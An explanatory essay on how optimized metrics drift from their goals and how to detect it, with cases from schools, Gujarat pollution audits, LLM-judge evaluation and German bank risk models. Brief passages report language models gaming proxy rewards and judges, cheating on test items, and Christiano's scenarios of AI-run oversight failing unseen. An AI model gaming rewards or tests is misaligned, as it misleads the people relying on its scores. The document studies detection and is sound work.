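# Detecting hidden gaps between optimized metrics and what they stand for

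## How a measured score drifts from what it stands for

Much of what people want from a school, a bank, a factory or an AI system is hard to measure, so they measure something related and use that to guide their decisions. The philosopher Sven Neth gives everyday examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*: people care about education but measure test scores, about health but measure step counts, and about good research but count citations. A *proxy* is a measured quantity that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. The *ground truth* is the goal itself, or the most direct measurement of it that anyone can get, however difficult it is to obtain.

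A proxy starts to drift from what it stands for when a reward depends on it. The *optimizer*, which collects the reward, may be a firm, a bank, an official or an AI system in training. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. People have since generalized his remark into "Goodhart's law", the claim that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The score can keep rising while the thing it stands for stalls or declines. This gap may go unnoticed until a bankruptcy, an explosion or a scandal, so the practical problem is to find it sooner.

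### The proxy gap

The *proxy gap* is a subtraction:

g = (proxy value) − (true value)

A positive g means that the proxy overstates what it stands for. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, uses this signed difference to compare ways of tuning language models, and requires both values to be on the same declared scale. If a school's pupils average 640 on a state test and 71 on a national one, the difference of 569 means nothing, and the state could raise it above 6,000 just by multiplying its scores by ten.

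One remedy is to convert both series to a shared unit. In a study of American school tests, reardon, Ho and Min (2026), in *Two Watches*, express each test's change in standard deviations of that test's own starting-year scores, after which the changes are comparable. Another remedy is to estimate an exchange rate. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored whether the answer was right. They estimated from the first tenth of training how many units of this reward went with one unit of correctness, called that number α, and then tracked

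gap(t) = [P(t) − P(0)] − α · [T(t) − T(0)]

where P is the proxy reward and T the true one. The proxy climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, the true reward stayed near zero, and the gap ended at about 1.1. The weak spot is α. Fitting it this way presumes that proxy and truth move together early on, which is doubtful for a reward that ignored correctness from the first step.

Their ground truth was also an imperfect measure. It gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On 320 test questions, the untrained model got 50% right and 40% wrong, for an average score of 0.10. The trained model mostly stopped answering. It got 7.2% right and about 3.7% wrong, for an average of roughly 0.035. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the "true" score fell by only about 0.065. This seems to support Wahi's advice that a study should state what its independent evaluation measures.

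The formula above tracks the change in g since the start, which is often more informative than the level of g. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has a constant gap of two, but it still shows correctly whether its owner is losing weight. Wahi makes the same point in symbols, noting that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks every option exactly as the true reward does, so choosing by it does no harm. A growing gap means that something has begun to move the proxy without moving the goal. If the misreporting is older than the records, however, the change will be zero and only the level can reveal it. The score and the true value should also be reported alongside g, because g rises by three whether the score rose by three while the true value stayed the same or the true value fell by three while the score stayed the same.

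Sometimes there is no agreed scale for measuring what a score stands for. In September 2026, after AI systems had begun to solve famous open problems, 25 winners of the Fields Medal wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as The Straits Times reported in *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has kept changing. They agree that understanding is the goal, but nobody has a way to measure it, so for now the size of the gap between solving problems and understanding is a matter of opinion.

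### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a proxy breaks its link to the goal. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, illustrates all four with basketball, where height is the usual proxy for ability.

*Regressional* failure comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, then picking the highest proxy values also favors large positive errors. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but a random seven-footer is probably worse than the best player of six foot three. When the error varies as much as the goal does and both follow a bell curve, someone whose proxy score is four points above average has an expected goal value only two points above average. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this the most benign of the four kinds of failure, since the option with the highest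 proxy value is still the best bet. But that depends on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relays a result that when extreme errors are common relative to extreme values of the goal, harder selection becomes useless, and when the errors have even heavier tails, it lowers the expected goal value. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional case is not Goodhart's law. The objection has some merit, because in the simple model people misread the relation between proxy and goal, but the relation itself never changes.

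*Extremal* failure happens when the proxy takes values outside the range where anyone has checked it. For example, height is a proxy for basketball ability, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at eight foot eleven, needed leg braces to walk.

In the *causal* kind, someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, a boy who wants to be taller notices that good basketball players are tall, so he takes up basketball. He gets better at the game without growing any taller. This kind does not occur when one only selects among existing cases without intervening in them.

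*Adversarial* failure requires a second party with its own goals. For example, aspiring professionals who know that scouts look at height may lie about theirs. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. It is named after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, possibly only a legend, that led people to breed them.

Detection depends on how each failure looks to someone who sees only the proxy. The extremal kind usually gives a hint, because the readings are unlike any before them. A listed height of eight foot eleven, for example, is enough to raise doubts about a player without a second measurement. Even this hint can vanish, as with the wind gauges Manheim and Garrabrant mention, which may read too low once the wind exceeds their limits. The other three kinds leave the proxy looking normal. Scores inflated by luck look like good scores. A causal failure looks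 like a policy that works, since the number moves when someone acts on it. A sensible adversary picks a believable lie, such as a player of six foot six claiming to be six foot eight. In these cases the gap is *latent*, meaning that it exists but no measurement in routine use shows it.

### Drift that passes for success

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) applied the worry to a whole society that hands its work to AI. Trial and error works well for any goal that gives quick, measurable feedback. To get Bob to vote for Alice, one can test a thousand messages and keep those that work. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice gives no such feedback. Similarly, reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than real control over resources. Human institutions already favor the measurable goals, and Christiano argues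 that machine learning widens the gap because it can search through vastly more strategies.

He expects people to notice at first and repair the proxies. The repairs work until the system becomes too complex for people to reason about. After that, the repairs themselves come from trial and error, judged by some easy measure. For example, police who start out reducing complaints end up suppressing them. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

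Such a decline can pass for success partly because the early gains are real. In Christiano's account, people do get richer for a while. The indicators that would normally reveal trouble are also the ones the systems are working to improve. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) adds that those who believe all is well can point to figures, while doubters may have only a vague sense that the world is worse than it could be. Clarke's example is CompStat, a system that American police departments use to track crime and that feeds into officers' promotion and pay. In one year New York's reported crime was down 80%, he writes, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40%. The exaggerated figure was easier to believe because crime had in fact fallen.

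Clarke suspects that AI would make such tampering harder to catch, because human institutions are at least somewhat open to inspection. Rohin Shah disagreed in a comment on the post, arguing that a machine-learning system is easier to inspect than a person, so replacing people one at a time need not make things worse. In Christiano's follow-up, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), society does nearly everything right. It audits the auditors and points a hundred cameras at every camera, and each repair works until machines are building and maintaining the sensors too. Then detection fails, and no report shows it. He presents this as a pessimistic scenario, with a worse outcome than he expects. Both pieces are arguments about the future and offer no measurements, but the mechanism they describe doesn't require advanced AI, because a check loses its value once the thing it checks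 helps produce the result.

A small model in Neth's paper, taken from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, shows why the early gains are real. The true value is x + y, the sum of two goods, but the proxy is x alone. Resources are finite, so 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and neither x nor y can go below zero. Maximizing the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Someone who starts at (3, 3) therefore drops from a true value of 6 to about 4.25, while someone who starts at (2, 2) rises from 4 to about 4.25. So pursuing a proxy does not always do net harm, and Neth criticizes earlier claims that came close to saying that it does.

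The route from (2, 2) is the interesting part. There is slack at first, so x can rise from 2 to 4 while y stays put, and the true value climbs from 4 to 6. After that, the last quarter-point of x costs two whole points of y. The proxy never falls, while the true value rises and then drops by almost a third. (Training an AI against a *reward model*, a model that predicts human judgments, can produce a similar curve.)

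### A slow decline seen as a collapse

The rest depends on how often anyone checks. Suppose a school district pays its staff a bonus based on a reading score it reports every quarter, while an outside body gives its own reading exam every four years. Both tests use a scale of 0 to 100, everyone knows the district's test is five points easier, and a comparison of the two has a margin of error of plus or minus four points. All the numbers are invented.

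| Year | District's score | True value | Gap g | Change in g since year 0 | Outside exam? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 60 | 5 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 67 | 62 | 5 | 0 | |
| 2 | 69 | 64 | 5 | 0 | |
| 3 | 71 | 65 | 6 | 1 | |
| 4 | 73 | 65 | 8 | 3 | yes |
| 5 | 75 | 64 | 11 | 6 | |
| 6 | 77 | 62 | 15 | 10 | |
| 7 | 79 | 59 | 20 | 15 | |
| 8 | 81 | 55 | 26 | 21 | yes |

For two years the teaching improves and both scores rise together. Then the staff run out of easy improvements and start drilling students for the quarterly test. In year 4 the exam score is 65, three points below what the district's score implied. Nobody worries, because the gap is within the margin of error and reading really has improved by five points since the start. The district's score then rises by half a point in each of the next sixteen quarterly reports.

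By year 8 the score is 81. A careful official subtracts the most recent known gap, 8, and expects the exam to show 73, but it shows 55. When the result is published, the district appears to have lost 18 points at once, though reading never fell by more than four points in any year. Ten of those points are a real decline over four years, and the other eight are progress that people believed in but that never happened.

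The size of the shock equals the interval between true measurements multiplied by the sum of the speeds at which the proxy rises and the truth falls, here 4 × (2 + 2.5) = 18. Halving the interval would roughly halve the shock at the same speeds, and it would also reveal the gap earlier. A yearly exam would have shown a discrepancy of six points in year 5, outside the margin and three years before the scandal. An exam every two years would have revealed the gap in year 6. The time between the first usable sign of a gap and the event that makes it public is the *lead time*. The four-yearly exam gave no lead time because its result was the event that made the gap public.

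American schools show a milder version of this in real data. States test nearly all their pupils every year, with consequences for the schools. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has far lower stakes, normally tests a sample every two years, typically about 1,750 students per state, subject and grade. Comparing the two from 2009 to 2024, Reardon and colleagues found that state tests overstated the two-year change on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. If that continued in one state for ten years, the gap would reach a quarter of a standard deviation. Some of the discrepancy may be innocent, since the tests cover different material. Teaching to the test and cheating are other possible causes.

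The same study also gives a reason not to trust the outside measurement too much. NAEP's two-year changes have a reliability of only 0.45, so over half of the variation in the observed changes is error. In some cases, a statistical estimate based on the biased state results was closer to the true NAEP change than NAEP's own figure was. A rare, unbiased check can be so noisy that a single alarming result proves little.

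### Five ways to look, and what to ask of them

The obvious solution is to measure the ground truth more often, but doing so everywhere often takes too many resources, and the optimizer may interfere with the measurements. Five methods are meant to get around these problems.

1. Random re-measurement takes a few items that someone has already reported, chosen by lot, and measures them again without warning (a *back-check*). The sample gives an estimate of the average gap, and the reporter cannot tell which items to be honest about.
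2. An *independent channel* is a second measurement whose result the optimizer can neither influence nor gain from influencing. The outside reading exam is one, as long as the district has no say in it and nobody's bonus depends on it.
3. An *adversarial audit* is a search for failures by someone whose task or profit is to find them. It suits rare and well-hidden problems, which a random sample can easily miss.
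4. A *stress test* is a calculation or trial of how a system would fare under conditions worse than those it now meets. The result depends on how bad the imagined conditions are, and the American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing theirs in the run-up to their rescue in 2008.
5. An *early-warning signal* is a statistical pattern that is supposed to appear before an abrupt change. It requires no direct measurement of the ground truth, which makes it cheap, and also means that everything hangs on the theory behind the pattern.

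Four questions apply to each of these. One is whether the check was independent of the optimizer. Wahi notes that a check can be independent in different ways. Giving new questions to the same judge will expose a system that memorized the old ones, but not one that learned which answers the judge rates highly. In a commercial system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised a judge's approval of the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge rated highly. The model's precision in identifying defects, measured separately, did not change.

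Another is lead time, or how early the check showed the gap. This trades off against the third, how often the check erred. A check can miss a real gap, as the exam did in year 4, or raise a false alarm. If the district's overseers had set their threshold at two points instead of four, they would have caught the problem in year 4 but also accused more honest districts. Even a test designed to catch cheating can err both ways. Wahi discusses test items with a deliberately wrong official answer, which a system should "pass" only if it has seen the answer key. But a system can also match the wrong answer by coincidence or because of a software bug, and one that cheats selectively can avoid detection.

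The last question is whether anyone acted on the result. Wahi treats detection and authority as separate matters of design, so someone has to decide beforehand whether a bad result means rejecting a change, undoing it, stopping the run or calling in a reviewer. An exam in year 5 would have helped the district's pupils only if the result had reached someone able and willing to suspend the bonus while the quarterly score was still rising.

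## Random re-measurement: pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must file a yearly audit of what they emit. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) traces the requirement to a lawsuit that farmers brought against the state in 1995 over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. The High Court ordered audits by outside firms in addition to the state's own inspections. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor's reading was a proxy for the pollution leaving the plant, and an auditor who wanted repeat business had good reason to report a low reading.

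Few people believed the audit reports, but as of 2010 nobody had measured the gap between reported and actual pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements. According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), a group of industrialists sued to end the scheme in 2005, complaining that the regulator had never done anything with the reports. They lost in 2010.

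### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, in the regions around the state's two largest cities. They took all 473 plants there that were subject to private audits and assigned 233 of them at random to a new system. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system ran for the audit years 2009 and 2010 and changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
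2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, measuring the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the audit visit. Auditors knew the odds but got no warning of the visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the bottom quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

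The accuracy score was a version of the proxy gap. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided by the standard deviation of the back-checks, then averaged across pollutants. The sign is the reverse of the usual one because lower readings look better here. Since the differences kept their signs, overstating one pollutant could offset understating another.

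To uncover any misreporting under the old system, the researchers also sent the colleges to re-measure pollution at a sample of control plants late in the second year. The auditors at those plants did not expect the checks, and the results did not affect their pay.

The readings for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke, were the most striking. Auditors reported 93% of control plants as within the legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter, but the back-checks found 59% of them above it. Most of the auditors' readings were also in a narrow band just below the limit. The back-check readings showed no such cluster. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, which suggests that some auditors were writing down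 a safe number without measuring anything.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, audits | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Average understatement, all pollutants (standard deviations) | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The 29% is the compliance rate in the audits (about 85%) minus the rate in the back-checks (about 56%). If some auditors wrongly failed a clean plant, the share of false passes was higher than 29%.

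Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system, so an influx of better auditors can't explain the change. Some false reporting continued, as the remaining bunching in particulate readings shows.

About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' research network J-PAL, reports this as a 28% fall. The improvement was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants were the ones that cut back. These plants had the most to fear, since the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases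 where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. A few extreme readings in the control group also affect the average, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because the plants concerned had long records of violations.

The back-checks were fairly independent because the colleges never audited plants of this class and so had no clients among them to please. Duflo and colleagues warn, though, that back-checkers might begin colluding with auditors over a longer period. The back-checks could also expose a false reading within weeks, in a system that had run for thirteen years without such a test. Their errors are harder to judge because a plant's emissions vary from day to day. One mismatch between an audit and a back-check proves little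 about the auditor, so the evidence has to come from averages.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

The experiment can't show whether the back-checks alone would have been enough, because every plant in the new system got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. The answer would be useful because a regulator could add back-checks to almost any reporting system.

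The parts may also depend on each other. An auditor with higher pay and no back-checks could keep the money and go on inventing numbers. With back-checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. Random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking the samples. If these arguments are right, the 80% can't be meaningfully divided among the parts.

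Two other findings offer some evidence on the separate effects of accuracy pay and back-checks, though neither comes from random assignment. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend, as one would expect if auditors had become more candid. But the new system had raised reported pollution from its first season, before anyone's pay depended on accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a client back-checked also reported more accurately at control plants afterwards, perhaps because they had learned that those plants could be back-checked too.

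### What became of the reform

The board's leadership approved the changes in 2012. Because a court had created the audits, a court also had to approve any change to them, which took until January 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors to plants at random, and plants have paid a fixed fee. According to J-PAL, this now applies across the state.

As of 2019, 3ie found, the board had not adopted the back-checks. Officials were still reviewing the audit reports, but no one was going back to the plants to measure again. A former official said the board had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. None of the officials explained why the back-checks were left out, though 3ie mentions money, staff and the influence of existing auditors as possible obstacles.

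This seems to fit poorly with the logic of the experiment. Random assignment and a fixed fee weaken the motive to lie, but only the back-checks measure whether the lying has stopped, and auditors can't be paid for accuracy without them. Gujarat's audits may well have become honest after 2015, but if they hadn't, the board would have had no routine way to find out, and the gap between reported and actual pollution would have been hidden again.

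India has since extended the idea nationwide, again only in part. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. The rules require random assignment of auditors and leave fees to later guidelines. They punish falsified data with suspension or debarment, but mention neither back-checks nor pay for accuracy. One clause also lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which seems to conflict with random assignment. In Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, the law students Nida Adeel and Viraj Thakur object that a government official's report overrides an auditor's whenever the two differ. Among other alternatives, they suggest that regulators review a random subset of audits, which would be close to the missing back-checks.

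The National Productivity Council was given the job of certifying and monitoring the auditors, according to Hindustan Times' *National Productivity Council to strengthen environmental compliance mechanisms*. The council belongs to a government department that promotes industry, so its own independence is open to question. In June 2026, the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, presented the new audits as a way to ensure strict adherence to environmental standards, according to ANI's *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). The guidelines could still add back-checks.

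### How many back-checks are enough

Suppose an auditor files n reports, a share f of them false, and the regulator back-checks each report with probability q. If a back-check always exposes a false report, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − qf)^n

because each report has a probability qf of being both false and checked. With Gujarat's figures, q = 0.2 and f = 0.29, the chance is about 45% after 10 reports and 95% after 50. An audit team with the maximum load of 15 plants, each visited three times a year, makes 45 visits. Counting each visit as one report, checking one in five would usually catch an average offender within about a year.

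The formula assumes that false reports are scattered evenly. If a few auditors fake every report and the rest are honest, each faker has an 89% chance of being caught within 10 reports. False reports are harder to catch once a reform has made them rare. At f = 0.05, roughly the rate under the new system, the chance of catching any is 10% after 10 reports and 40% after 50.

Estimating the size of the gap is a different task from catching a liar. With m back-checks, the estimate and its 95% margin of error are

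ḡ ± 1.96 · s/√m

where ḡ is the average difference between report and back-check, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. For a share such as f, s is √(f(1 − f)). If the true share is 29%, then 100 back-checks give a margin of about 9 percentage points and 400 give about 4.4. Halving the margin takes four times the work. The total number of reports hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, which makes sampling attractive for very large systems.

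These margins assume independent readings, but readings of seven pollutants from one plant's chimney and drain provide less information than seven readings from seven plants. Duflo and colleagues allowed for this in the standard error on their 29%, which is 2.3 points, so the plausible range is about 24% to 33%.

Sampling does much worse with rare failures. If a share f of all reports is false, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − f)^n, which drops to 5% when f is about 3/n. So n clean checks show, with 95% confidence, only that f is below about 3/n. Fifty clean back-checks are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 6%, and 300 with a rate as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean checks, or 82 years of work for a crew that visits one plant a day. Random checks may still be adequate if each failure is minor, but not if a single one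 can blow up a refinery.

### Correcting a cheap measure with a few true ones

Back-checks can also repair the score. Over both years of the experiment, auditors reported 82.8% of readings at control plants as within the limits. The back-checks showed that such reports overstate compliance by 28.8 points. Subtracting one from the other gives an estimate of 54% for all the control plants that filed, including those that nobody back-checked. (This is rough, since the back-checks there covered only the last season and the researchers didn't choose all the plants at random.)

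Statisticians call the general method *prediction-powered inference*. One measures everything cheaply, measures a small random sample properly as well, and uses the sample to estimate and remove the cheap measure's bias. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the basic version as

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) Σ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the average of the proxy over a large set of items. For each of the m items in the small sample, Ŷⱼ is the proxy value and Yⱼ the true one, so the second term is the average proxy gap. If the small sample is drawn at random from the same population, the result is right on average however bad the proxy is, but a bad proxy makes it imprecise.

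The paper applies this to AI judges, language models that grade other models' answers. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 2,000 answers. People and the judge then both grade a separate random sample of 100 answers. The judge passes 14 answers that the people fail and fails 2 that they pass, so it overstates the pass rate by 12 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 68%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
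|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 2,000 answers | 80% | ±1.8 points |
| People alone, 100 answers | 66% | ±9.3 points |
| Judge corrected by people | 68% | ±7.7 points |

The judge's own figure looks by far the most precise, but its narrow margin of error accounts only for random variation in which answers it graded and ignores its bias. The correction improves modestly on human grading alone here, by about as much as another 46 human grades would. A judge that disagreed with people less often would save more human grading.

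Uncorrected scores can even rank two models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. PPI++, a refinement of the formula above that relies less on the judge when the judge is poor, ranked the models correctly but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, about three times its true lead. Its confidence interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, narrowly excluded the true value.

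The judge in this case was barely usable. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as the share of right answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus one, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. The judge scored 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Another correction estimates the judge's error rates once and reuses them for both models. Because the judge's quality differed so much between the two, this correction put Gemma 33 points behind, which was much worse than no correction. A regulator would make the same mistake by back-checking one auditor and applying the resulting error rate to another.

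Arawjo (2026) argues in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that an LLM judge's scores need correction even when they agree closely with human ratings. Researchers often report "substantial agreement" and then run their statistical tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. In Arawjo's simulations, this produced too many false discoveries, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A plausible explanation is that when a judge has little random error, even a small systematic bias looks statistically significant. Arawjo's free software package applies the correction through prediction-powered versions of nine common tests and requires at least 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, the correction is worth using when the squared correlation between judge and human scores is at least 0.4, and below 0.2 the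 judge is too poor to use.

### Where back-checks break down

This arithmetic depends on the sample being random and the optimizer not knowing what is in it. Gujarat's ordinary audits didn't meet the second condition, because auditors scheduled their visits in advance. A plant could switch on its filters or run its boiler at a lower load for the day. (Carmakers could do much the same in laboratory emissions tests, which is one reason for testing on the road.) Duflo and colleagues raise this possibility because it could make their estimate of the reform's effect on reporting too low. It also makes the 29% harder to interpret. Some auditors may have honestly recorded emissions that a plant had lowered for the visit, while the back-check ten days later measured them on a normal day. Still, the bunching and the suspiciously low fees suggest that many readings were invented. The distinction may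 not matter much to the regulator, since the report is misleading either way.

Telling auditors the odds of a back-check does no harm and probably helps deter false reports, but the deterrent weakens if they can predict which reports will be checked. If the regulator checks exactly every fifth report, an auditor who has worked out the pattern can falsify the other four at no risk, though the official rate is still 20%. Even Gujarat's back-checks were slightly predictable, because they usually came within a couple of weeks of an audit, so a plant could have stayed clean for two weeks and then polluted more.

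Back-checks also miss plants that file no audit. About 30% of the plants in the experiment filed none in a given year, some because they had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in the control group were not filing. They could see this only because their final survey covered every plant, whether or not it had filed.

The hardest cases are goals that nobody can measure properly. A competent crew can measure the dust in a chimney, but essay quality and mathematical understanding have no right answer in the same sense, so the "true" sample has to consist of human ratings. If those ratings are too high by b, the corrected estimate will also be too high by b, however many ratings one collects. Human raters and an AI judge may both overrate confident prose, and then the measured gap between them will be small even though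 both are wrong. Arawjo leaves this problem to other work, and it also affects human checks of reward models. Random re-measurement can still show whether the proxy score is drifting away from careful human judgment, but how useful that is depends on whether careful judgment is harder to fool.

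## Comparison with outside data: banks' default estimates and LIBOR

A supervisor who doubts a bank's estimate of a company's chance of going bankrupt next year can compare it with figures from elsewhere, such as the defaults that follow, another bank's estimate for the same company or the interest rate on the loan. A back-check like Gujarat's isn't possible, because no inspector can visit a company and measure that chance. The other figures often exist already, so the comparison takes little work, but each of them can differ from an honest estimate for innocent reasons.

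### How a low estimate saves capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Regulators set a minimum ratio of capital to *risk-weighted assets*, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, develops the standards, and governments write them into law. Under the first Basel agreement, from 1988, an ordinary corporate loan of €100 million counted in full. At a ratio of 8%, the bank needed €8 million of capital for it, regardless of how risky the borrower was.

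The second agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, was supposed to fix this crudeness. A bank could use its own models if its supervisor approved them. The main input is the *probability of default* (PD), the chance that a borrower fails to pay within a year. In the simpler version, the supervisor supplies the other inputs. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much the borrower will owe at default and what share of that it will lose. A formula turns these numbers into a risk weight.

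This made the PD a proxy that banks had a financial incentive to lower. For a typical large corporate loan, lowering the PD from 1.5% to 0.8% cuts the risk weight from about 90% to 75%, according to Plosser and Santos (2014) in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*. That frees €1.2 million of capital on a €100 million loan at a capital ratio of 8%. Plosser and Santos also point out that the rules specified no penalty for a model that performed badly.

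### German loans before and after approval

German supervisors approved banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, which created a natural experiment. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2015) studied it using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 banks, only 45 applied to use their own models, but those 45 made about half of the loans. Each of the 45 agreed on a schedule with the supervisor years ahead, had to move each portfolio all at once, and could not move it back.

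During the transition, these banks reported PDs for all their corporate loans, but a lower PD reduced required capital only where the supervisor had already approved the model. Elsewhere the old fixed weights applied. Behn and colleagues could therefore compare estimates that affected capital with estimates that didn't, often from the same bank.

| German corporate loans, 2008–2012 | Awaiting approval | Approved model |
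|---|---|---|
| Average estimated PD | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 1.9–2.6% | 2.1–3.0% |
| Average risk weight | 61.6% | 49.0% |
| Average interest rate | 7.7% | 8.9% |

The approved models underestimated the default rate by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, while the estimates that didn't affect capital were about right on average. Loans rated with the approved models also lost at least as much money as the others, so their lower risk weights were hard to justify by better collateral.

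Portfolios that moved early may have differed from those that moved late, but banks generally started where they had the most data, so the early models should have been the better ones. Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, one with an approved model and one still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default within a year, and the bank whose capital requirement depended on the estimate still tended to give the lower one.

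Interest rates suggest that the banks knew about the risk and charged for it while reporting less of it to the supervisor. Borrowers paid about 0.9 percentage points more on loans under approved models, and they paid more even when the comparison was between loans to the same company in the same year. This evidence is indirect because the register contains no interest rates. Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment patterns and companies' total interest payments, which they could do for only a small part of the sample. A bank may also charge more because the borrower can't get a loan elsewhere.

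To address that last possibility, they used the fact that the capital formula is steeper at low PDs. Cutting the PD by half a percentage point lowers the risk weight almost four times as much for a company with a PD of 1% as for one with a PD of 3%. If banks were understating PDs to save capital, the understatement should be greatest for apparently safe borrowers, and it was. Market power over a whole portfolio wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

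The approved models underpredicted defaults even in the recovery, when default rates were falling, so the underprediction does not seem to be only an effect of starting the sample in 2008, when a recession could make honest forecasts look too low. The advanced approach gives banks more freedom, yet under it risk weights were lower in most years and losses were higher. One would expect the reverse if the underprediction had an innocent cause, such as supervisors forcing banks to stick with rigid models.

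*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, published 2022) concludes that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. It took years for anyone to show this publicly. The central bank had been collecting both the estimates and the defaults since 2008, and German rules already required banks to check their models against defaults every year, but the first versions of the study date from 2014.

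### Several banks, one borrower

Supervisors need not wait for defaults if several banks have lent to the same company. In the United States, large loans often come from a syndicate, a group of banks that each take a share. Plosser and Santos used confidential supervisory data in which fifteen very large banks reported their PDs every quarter. The data covered 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, they subtracted the median estimate in the syndicate from each bank's own:

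ΔPD = (bank's PD) − (median PD for the same loan in the same quarter)

One bank's estimates were on average 0.32 percentage points below the median and another's were 0.47 above it, a wide spread when the typical loan had a probability of default of 0.7%. If banks differed only by chance, these differences would average out to about zero for every bank.

Banks with less capital reported lower risk. A bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point lower reported PDs about 0.07 points lower. When Plosser and Santos weighted loans by size, the difference between weakly and strongly capitalized banks reached about one percentage point. The link also held within individual banks over time, so it can't be explained by some banks always being more optimistic about risk and therefore holding less capital. The weaker banks' PDs were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged,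 as one would expect if the banks left some of what they knew out of their PDs.

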